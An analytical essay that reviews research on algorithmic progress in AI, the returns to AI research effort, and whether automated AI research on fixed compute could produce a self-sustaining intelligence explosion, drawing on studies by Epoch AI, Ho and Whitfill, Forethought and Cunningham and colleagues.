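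Algorithmic efficiency seems to have improved several-fold a year, and a tenfold annual gain is plausible if post-training counts. Epoch AI provides a check by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Comparisons of this kind imply a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

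### Old methods at different scales

All the estimates in the table assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so one that halves the compute a small model needs would also halve it for a large model. On that assumption, the 2025 benchmark study calculated that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, a little over half the frontier's actual pace.

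In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models with old and new methods and measuring how much more compute each older method needed to reach the same loss.

They began with a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They varied the activation function, which shapes the signals between layers, the way the model represents word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. They also varied the optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of those adjustments. Most of the modern versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

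The savings from separate improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a fully modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was actually 7.9 times as efficient.

The team didn't test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for these changes raised the total to about 76-fold. The older study's total was 22,000-fold, so a factor of almost 300 remained unexplained.

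The team then trained three series of models at increasing sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. One used modern transformers, another used "retro" transformers with four of the later improvements reversed, and the third used LSTMs. For each series, the team fitted a power law to the loss above the floor, as in the Chinchilla formula.

The exponent relating remaining error to compute was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of a modern transformer's remaining error but only 14% of an LSTM's, so the LSTM falls further behind as runs get larger. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The two transformer series improved with compute at almost the same rate, which suggests that the later components provide about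 the same saving at any scale.

The switch to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data also matters more for large models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from the published scaling laws instead of measuring it. They then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

| Change in method | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, in logarithms |
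|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 operations, close to the scale of the experiments, the combined gain from all the changes could be only about 20-fold. Over a decade, that would be less than the 32-fold hardware improvement under Moore's law.

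The 88% is much less certain than the general finding. The study ran on eight graphics chips for three days, and its main result extrapolates the measured trends by about five orders of magnitude. A 25% change in the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Earlier work on speech likewise found that transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did, but several other studies found that architecture hardly changed the exponent.

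If the finding holds, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in being trained with more and more compute, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. A study that uses the LSTM as its baseline will therefore find rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody invents a new algorithm in that period.

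### What if compute stopped growing?

An extreme toy case shows why better algorithms might stop paying off. Suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. (A here stands for the quality of methods on an arbitrary scale.) Better methods raise capability only while there is enough compute to make use of them.

| Year | T | A | Capability |
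|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 1,600 |

In the first two years, compute and methods both double annually and capability rises 16-fold. Using year 0 methods with compute of 40 would have given a capability of only 400, so an analyst would credit the remaining fourfold gain to algorithms. That correctly describes what happened, but the same research would not have raised capability if compute had stayed at 10. From year 2 onwards, methods keep doubling but compute is fixed, so capability stays constant. The unused improvements remain available, and raising compute to 160 in year 4 would immediately lift capability to 25,600 without further research.

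The experiments don't support a conclusion this severe. Transformers beat LSTMs even in tiny models, and their advantage depends on how much compute is used, not on whether it is growing. If a company had still been using LSTMs in 2023, with its compute frozen at that year's level, discovering the transformer would have made it 352 times as efficient, on Gundlach and colleagues' figures. A future method that makes better use of scale could also bring a large gain immediately, because training runs are already so large.

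If compute were frozen, progress could no longer come from using existing methods in ever larger training runs. It would depend on how often researchers found new methods that helped at the existing scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithmic progress could produce a rapid takeoff while total compute stays constant.

History may be a poor guide to how much algorithms can improve without larger training runs, because researchers knew that compute was growing. Training runs grew several times larger each year, so a method that improved with scale was worth far more than one that saved a fixed percentage of compute. Researchers may well have looked for methods that improved with scale and found them. They might have discovered quite different methods if they had spent the same decade trying to get more from a fixed amount of compute.

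The GPT-2 example gives this reply some support. The target was small and fixed, yet training time fell 700-fold in seven years, much more than the experiments on individual components would suggest. Faster code may explain part of the difference. However, companies have long wanted small models that are cheap to run, so they had good reason to look for improvements at a fixed size. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6 times a year, doubling roughly every 18 months. Epoch AI's review also considers large gains at fixed compute probably quite hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already. That inference is weaker if people were mostly looking elsewhere.

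Limited compute can also lead a laboratory to discard good ideas. A method that excels in large models may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the method it would replace.

But larger runs probably don't explain all of the progress. According to the Epoch AI review, capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely explanation.

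### Better data counts as algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include the effect of better training data, because it also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The 2024 study states that its method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data account for a large part of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms.

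Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He writes that their architecture and training setup are almost identical, but that Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text that other models had generated to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Developers also pay specialists to write questions and worked answers, and build imitation websites and software for training models. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which, as far as he could tell, came mostly from AI laboratories.

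Millidge acknowledges that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence. As a direct test, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han ran a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The data ranged from pages linked on Reddit to a much larger web collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

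With 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. The gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments didn't simply multiply either.

The result supports Millidge for small models, but it may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of it. Much research on model design also aimed to keep very large runs stable, and a test that trains only small models doesn't measure that benefit. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than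 the older Reddit-based data, probably because the tests mostly resembled ordinary web writing.

Training data may also help explain why estimates based on benchmarks tend to exceed those based on loss. Developers choose data to teach the skills that benchmarks test, so benchmark scores can rise much faster than a model's ability to predict ordinary text. That rise reflects both real skill in mathematics and programming and preparation for the kinds of questions benchmarks use.

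The data argument is encouraging for automated research in one respect. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that AI researchers could test many changes to data by training models on different versions and comparing the results. Progress of this kind may also depend less on ever larger runs. In its review, Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion just by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, though it doesn't claim to know how far that could go.

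But most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web scrape, and filtering can't add text that the scrape didn't contain. Synthetic data might get around this limit, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

Returns to research are also harder to measure when developers buy improvements from human experts. If a laboratory pays thousands of specialists to write training examples, efficiency rises, but a count of its researchers and chips leaves out part of what produced the gain. This makes the researchers look more productive than they are. An AI system that replaced the researchers would still need the specialists or a substitute for them.

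Millidge is more sceptical. He argues that if models need experts to demonstrate one skill after another, they still lack the general ability to learn that an artificial general intelligence would have, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. He thinks this process is unlikely to suddenly bootstrap itself to superintelligence. His argument seems right for data that people must write by hand. It is less persuasive for mathematics and for programming, which makes up a good deal of AI research, because in both fields AI systems can generate problems and check the answers themselves.

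## How much progress does additional research effort buy?

Nobody can judge the returns to AI research from the pace of algorithmic progress alone. A threefold gain in efficiency is impressive if research effort grew by a tenth, and much less so if it grew tenfold. The return to research, r, takes both into account. In the Jones model, progress is steady when the boost from growing effort exactly cancels the drag from harder problems:

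λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging this gives r, or λ/β, as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so an analyst can estimate r without knowing either exponent.

Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Growth this fast is easiest to measure as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, which is 1.10 for a tripling. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r = 1.10/1.10 = 1. At that value, if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, their progress would neither speed up nor slow down. The table shows how much r changes when either rate changes.

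| Yearly growth of efficiency | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3× | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 6× | 2.58 | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| 10× | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.43 |

All four efficiency rates are published estimates. Threefold is the usual figure for pretraining, sixfold comes from benchmark scores, and tenfold is Anson Ho's best guess for the whole training process. The lowest is Gundlach's figure for progress with model size and data held fixed. If effort tripled each year, r would range from 0.43 to 2.10 depending only on which estimate is used.

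Undercounting effort matters only if the missing part grew at a different rate from the rest. An analyst who overlooks half the researchers every year still gets the right growth rate. But if staff doubled each year while total effort grew fivefold because of experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas), an analyst who counted only staff would estimate r at 1.58 when the true value was 0.68.

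The shortcut also requires steady progress, but research budgets at AI companies have not been steady. For example, suppose a field has a true r of 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5), and research effort that has long doubled every year starts growing fivefold a year. Efficiency takes time to respond, so the measured ratio immediately falls to about 0.52 and is still about 1.0 two years later. Estimates from a period of rapidly accelerating investment may therefore be too low.

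### Estimates from chess and other software

The main source of estimates is a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which Epoch AI summarises. Their best data come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each improvement raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and his coauthors convert each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measure effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. On a normal approximation, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

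For each of four other fields, the team had only an average rate of software progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing relevant work, then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Because each field had only one growth rate, the initial assumptions still influence the estimates.

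Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, collected these results and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain on large problems, across many classes of algorithm, was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, and 28 divided by 7 gives an r of about 4.

| Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Uncertainty |
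|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Authors | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Authors | 3.5 | Not significantly above 1 |
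| Algorithms in general, effort for 1970–2014 | Programmers and graduates | about 4 | Very rough |

Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1, but Epoch AI gives it the most weight because it has the best data. The estimate for algorithms in general deserves very little weight, since most programmers and computer science graduates never design an algorithm. All of these estimates are much higher than those for the whole American economy, where Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Software research does seem to have unusually good returns, though nobody knows whether they are good enough.

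Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same Bayesian method to language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimate was above 1 and higher than those for image recognition and reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty was again very large.

These studies also measure different kinds of efficiency. The image recognition figure concerns the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much practice a system needs. A feedback loop on fixed chips depends instead on inference efficiency, which is how much useful work a trained model can do with a given amount of compute. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 therefore does not always have its usual meaning.

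### Adjustments for capability

Forethought argues that these estimates leave out much of what improves AI software. Post-training methods, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools, multiply the gains from better training, and counting them might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again, because a model that can do a new kind of work adds more to research than one that does the same work more efficiently. Forethought counts a capability gain as one "doubling" of software if it increases the AI's intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. With these additions, its best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

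Both adjustments are large and rest on judgement. For the same effort, doubling r doubles the logarithmic growth rate of software, so an efficiency gain of 3 times a year becomes 9 times. That is close to Ho's best guess for the whole training process, so the first doubling seems reasonable. A second doubling implies 81-fold progress a year. Forethought evidently doesn't apply both in full, since doubling an r of 1.4 twice would give 5.6.

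There is also some risk of counting the same improvement twice. If a laboratory uses a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model for the same money, the new capability is the efficiency gain in another form. But benchmark scores and compute savings could easily fail to reflect the value of a model that can run an experiment from start to finish when its predecessor could only write parts of the code.

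For comparison, Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought concludes that an r of 1 to 4 would make software fairly similar to hardware, though it thinks the hardware figures may be somewhat too high. The hardware estimates show that high returns can last for decades. They are weaker evidence about research on a fixed stock of equipment, because chip makers kept building better factories throughout.

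### Ho and Whitfill's correction

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill objected that laboratories had been adding computers as well as people. If experimental compute and staff both grew, attributing all the progress to staff overstates what extra researchers could achieve alone. The problem is serious for self-directed research on fixed chips, where the number of AI researchers rises but computing power does not.

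They divided research effort into experimental compute K and labour L:

R = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute. If compute rises by 1% and labour stays the same, effort rises by ε%. The calculation uses figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, with growth rates in natural logarithms.

| Input | Value | Yearly multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0× | Training efficiency of language models |
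| Growth of compute | 1.3 | 3.7× | OpenAI's spending on compute |
| Growth of labour | 0.85 | 2.3× | OpenAI's staff count |
| Weight on compute, ε | 0.67 | | Compute's share of research spending |

Effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, so r = 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This is the return when compute and labour grow together. If AI systems supply all the labour on fixed chips, doubling A doubles L but leaves K unchanged, so effort rises by a factor of only 2^0.33, or 1.26. The return for self-directed research is therefore 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. With λ = 0.6, each doubling of A would take about 1.35 times as long as the previous one.

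Crediting staff with all of the progress would have given 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, which implies that progress accelerates. The corrected result implies a fairly rapid slowdown.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same threefold cut to their estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and all of them fell below 1, as any r below 3 would. The cut would still leave r above 1 for SAT solvers (3.5 becomes about 1.2) and at the top of Forethought's range (4 becomes 1.3).

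Some inputs are more reliable than others. The staff figure agrees with the twofold to threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues report for the leading laboratories, but it includes people who do no research. This matters little, because halving the growth of labour only raises the final result from 0.32 to 0.36. The compute figure comes from spending and may not account for better chips, which have delivered about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. If it doesn't, true growth was nearer 1.7 and the result falls to 0.26.

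The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their stock and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two. Across this range, the corrected r lies between 0.23 and 0.40. A spending share equals an elasticity only if the company buys in competitive markets and spends so that the last dollar on compute is worth as much as the last dollar on people. If OpenAI wanted more compute than it could get, compute's true weight was probably higher than its share of spending.

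Efficiency growth could change the answer more than any other input. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, r for combined effort rises from 0.96 to 2.0, and the corrected value rises from 0.32 to 0.66. The corrected value would exceed 1 only if efficiency grew more than about 33-fold a year. That rate is within Ho's later 80% interval for the whole training process (2- to 50-fold), but well above his best guess. These figures make a fairly strong case against an acceleration on fixed chips, but the case depends a good deal on the disputed rate of efficiency growth.

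### The defence of higher values

Forethought also lowered its estimate of r, from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, to allow for fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill would divide r by three instead of two, which is a modest difference. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting values, which are up to 4 for Forethought and 0.96 from the OpenAI figures.

One of its arguments for the milder cut is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers find a way to train a model with a tenth of the compute, the same chips can test ten times as many ideas on models of that size. Fixed hardware would therefore support more experiments as algorithms improve.

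Past efficiency gains also reduced the compute that experiments needed, so the historical record already contains this benefit. Including it in the forecast but not in the past data counts it twice. Suppose every gain in A reduces the compute needed per experiment in full proportion. On the OpenAI figures, effective experimental compute then grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year, total effort grew by 1.89, and r is 0.58, which is higher than 0.32 but still below 1. In this model, an allowance for experiments needing less compute can never move r across 1 if it applies equally to past and future.

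Forethought's other arguments don't have this problem because they concern things that past researchers couldn't do on the same scale. A very large AI workforce could check every experiment for bugs before it runs, watch it constantly, stop it as soon as the result is clear and compare the outcome with all earlier work. It could also concentrate on prompting and other methods that need little compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise argues that spending more labour on designing and selecting experiments could reduce the number needed.

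All of these would make research less dependent on compute and so shrink the penalty for fixed chips, but they wouldn't necessarily raise r above 1. On the OpenAI figures, removing the penalty entirely only restores r to 0.96. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.0 before the penalty, and compute's weight would have to fall below about one half for r to exceed 1. The optimistic case therefore needs faster past progress than the 3 times a year that Ho and Whitfill assumed, however well AI systems design their experiments.

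Forethought also argues that high returns could last. At the physical limit of what software can achieve on given hardware, r must be zero because more research would not help. But there is no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first systems that can replace human researchers. Those systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. This makes a sudden collapse in r less likely, though it is not evidence about r's present value.

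The newest estimate falls between the two sides. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance research organisation GovAI distinguishes between AI becoming more efficient at tasks it can already do and AI becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks. He finds that efficiency progress is "on the knife-edge" of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require if compute and human labour were fixed. Such an acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, each of which draws the uncertain inputs at random. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other parameters combined.

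Tadepalli's measure also resolves some of the confusion over capability adjustments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines efficiency as useful output per unit of inference compute on automated tasks. Better code from the same amount of compute counts as an efficiency gain, and only the ability to do another task counts as a capability gain. This prevents double counting, but it assumes that quality and compute are interchangeable within a task, so that one outstanding answer is worth some number of adequate answers that each take less compute. That assumption seems plausible for routine code but more doubtful for choosing what to study.

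### The rising cost of each unit of progress

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

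The two findings about progress and cost are consistent, because a company that increases its budget fast enough can make faster progress each year even if each gain costs more than the last.

Ideas getting harder to find means that β is above zero, which all the estimates of r so far already assume. This rules out the most explosive models, such as the one in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, where nothing gets harder, but it doesn't settle whether a workforce that grows with its own results could keep up with the rising difficulty. For example, if spending and efficiency both triple every year, each year's gain costs three times as much as the last, yet r is exactly 1. Rising difficulty implies a slowdown on fixed chips only if each doubling of A takes more than twice as much research effort as the last.

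Dollars are also an imperfect measure of effort. Spending understates the growth of compute because chips keep improving, but it can overstate the growth of labor. If companies bid up the salaries of the same few hundred experts, progress costs more even though the amount of research and its difficulty have not changed.

### Why the same history fits different answers

The deeper difficulty is that the possible causes of progress, such as staff and compute, all grew steadily at the same time, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed. Models that give compute different weights fit the same history equally well but imply very different results for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips. The table uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for staff and compute and varies only the weight on compute.

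| Weight on compute | r for combined effort (efficiency 3× a year) | r on fixed chips (3× a year) | r on fixed chips (10× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Efficiency triples every year in all five rows of the second and third columns, so data on that steady trend cannot show which row is correct. The second column hardly varies because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. The third varies more than fivefold because it covers the case where only one of them grows. For r on fixed chips to exceed 1, compute's weight must be below about 0.16 if efficiency tripled each year, or below 0.53 if it grew tenfold each year.

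The quality of researchers causes a similar problem. A laboratory that triples its staff may have to hire less experienced people, in which case true effort grows more slowly than headcount and r is higher than it looks. But better pay may have drawn exceptional people into AI from other fields, which would make r lower than it looks. AI assistants add research effort that a count of employees misses, so if their help grew quickly, recent estimates that count only people overstate r. Purchased training data has the same effect on estimates that count only researchers and chips, if spending on data grew faster than those inputs.

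Laboratories also learn from one another and from universities. For example, the residual connections in modern language models, which let information skip past layers of a network, drew heavily on work in image recognition. Counts of language model papers or of OpenAI's staff and chips leave out that contribution. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this omission makes estimates of r too low, because academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than those of the laboratories. If outside research deserves half the weight and grew by an illustrative 0.3 log units a year, while OpenAI's own effort grew by 1.15, then total effort grew by about 0.73, and r for combined effort rises from 0.96 to 1.5. However, they also note that outside ideas may be less useful if they fail at the scale of frontier models.

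Even a precise value of r would leave the pace of an acceleration uncertain, because r is only the ratio of λ to β. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, but also if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25. When effort grows in proportion to A, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last with the first pair of values and 0.97 times as long with the second. After ten doublings, the doubling time would have fallen by half with the first pair and by less than a third with the second.

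Forecasts of self-directed research also apply the model far outside the conditions that produced the data. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while full automation might multiply the research workforce many times in a short period. The model puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so an unlimited workforce would make unlimited progress at once. In practice, some experiments need the results of earlier ones, and all of them take time to run. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version gives more plausible results at the extremes but is harder to estimate.

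### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing records, and that experiments would now be more useful. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each researcher improves the software. Random assignment matters because a well-run laboratory gives more chips to its most promising projects. If the teams with the most compute make the most progress, that might be because they had better ideas to begin with.

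If a laboratory doubled the compute of half its teams, and λ = 0.6, those teams should progress about 32% faster than the others if the weight on compute is 0.67, but only about 9% faster if it is 0.2. A trial could in principle distinguish these results, but it might need many teams, since one very good idea can be worth more than dozens of ordinary ones. Changing the number of researchers while keeping compute fixed would measure the effect of labour in the same way.

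A single trial of this kind would not be enough to estimate β. The laboratory would have to repeat it after its methods had improved and check whether the same people and chips now achieved less. The teams in the second trial would need to be about as able as those in the first, which is hard to arrange if people have learned from their earlier work or have better AI assistants. A trial that doubles a budget would also provide only weak evidence about what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and compute stays fixed.

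Another proposal is to test how well methods discovered in small training runs work in larger ones. If they reliably carry over, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and compute's weight might be lower than OpenAI's budget suggests. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a company can predict how one method will behave as it is scaled up. Choosing between new methods is harder because the advantage of one over another can change with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

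Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have begun to test this in small models through experiments with old and new recipes. The equivalent test for frontier models would need enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a handful of companies could do it. Outsiders could still learn something from a cheaper check that Ho and Whitfill suggest, which is whether important innovations come mostly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

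## When would AI's own contribution outweigh diminishing returns?

The return to research, r, describes how much algorithmic progress a laboratory gets from extra research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration also depends on how much that progress adds to research effort by making AI systems more capable. The simplest models assume that improving algorithms by some proportion increases research effort by the same proportion, but the link is less direct while AI systems mostly assist people.

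Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for when this loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

### The strength of the loop

Suppose a new method raises algorithmic efficiency, A, by 1%. Capability then rises by some percentage, the capability response. The effort response is the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1% rise in capability. Multiplying these two elasticities gives the total percentage rise in research effort.

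In the Jones model, the extra effort raises A's growth rate by λ times that total, while greater difficulty lowers the growth rate by β%. Progress therefore speeds up if

λ × effort response × capability response > β

Dividing both sides by β gives

r × effort response × capability response > 1

The left-hand side measures the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general notation, in which λ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort and 1 − β is their elasticity with respect to A. The two versions are identical for the Jones model.

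If r is 1.2 and every 1% gain in A raises research effort by 1%, the loop has a strength of 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the same gain raises effort by only 0.5%, the strength is 0.6. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A then takes about 15% longer than the last. AI contributes to its own improvement in both cases, but in the second it doesn't contribute enough to offset the growing difficulty.

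The r in this formula is the return when people, experimental compute and AI labour all grow together, which was 0.96 on the OpenAI figures. The lower figure of 0.32 already includes a penalty for fixed chips. The formula includes that penalty in the effort response, so using 0.32 would count it twice.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the capability response they use 6.5, the number of ECI points that accompany each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. This assumes that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as the same proportional gain in compute. (They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, which seems an odd choice, but a different scale would change the two responses in opposite directions and leave their product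 the same.)

With these values, the loop sustains itself if the effort response exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Doubling A adds 4.5 points, which at the threshold rate doubles research effort, so the threshold matches the simple model in which effort grows in proportion to A.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

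No study measures the effort response directly, so the paper makes a rough estimate from the previous two years. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, in a survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56.

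The gap between 9% and 15% looks small, but it compounds. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by about 11 or 12 instead of 4. (The 15% is a logarithmic growth rate. As an ordinary percentage it is nearer 17%.)

The calibration also implies that better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year. At the threshold, those 7 points would triple research effort, the same growth that laboratories have so far had to get by hiring people and adding chips. At 9% per point, the 7 points would raise effort only about 1.9-fold. In that case, if a laboratory stopped adding people and chips, AI's help would replace only part of the missing growth, and progress would slow.

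| Return to research, r | Capability response | Growth in effort needed over 16 points | Loop strength if effort grew fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 27× | 0.42 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 12× | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 5× | 0.84 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.4× | 1.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 55× | 0.35 |
| 1.63 | 4 | 12× | 0.56 |

The last two rows use the lower capability response of about 4 implied by Epoch AI's data on the Llama models. This response is inconsistent with an r of 1, and combining the two makes the loop look very weak. If compute alone raises the index more slowly, better algorithms must have produced more of the observed gains. The study that found the lower response also estimated that efficiency grew sixfold a year, which raises r to 1.63 if effort tripled. The higher r almost exactly offsets the lower response, so the threshold is less sensitive than r to the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

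The effort response has no such safeguard. In a METR note on their paper, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress. They don't think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out the money that better models bring in, which buys more chips and data. In a fuller version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, and that acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. If the research loop contributed 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. They don't estimate the economic loops, because that would require five more elasticities and because economic feedback is slower.

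### From one researcher's uplift to a laboratory's effort

The 9% estimate is probably too high because it equates a fourfold uplift for staff with a fourfold rise in the whole laboratory's research effort. That would be true even if the staff had judged their own uplift correctly, which Cunningham and colleagues think very unlikely.

An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. The calculation from OpenAI's budget gave labour about one third of the weight in research effort and experimental compute the rest. If compute stays fixed and each employee becomes four times as productive, research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is only 3% per point, and the loop's strength falls to 0.19. Meeting the condition through labour alone would have required those 16 points to make each person about 1,600 times as productive.

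This weighting may be too harsh, since some of the help from AI systems also saves compute.

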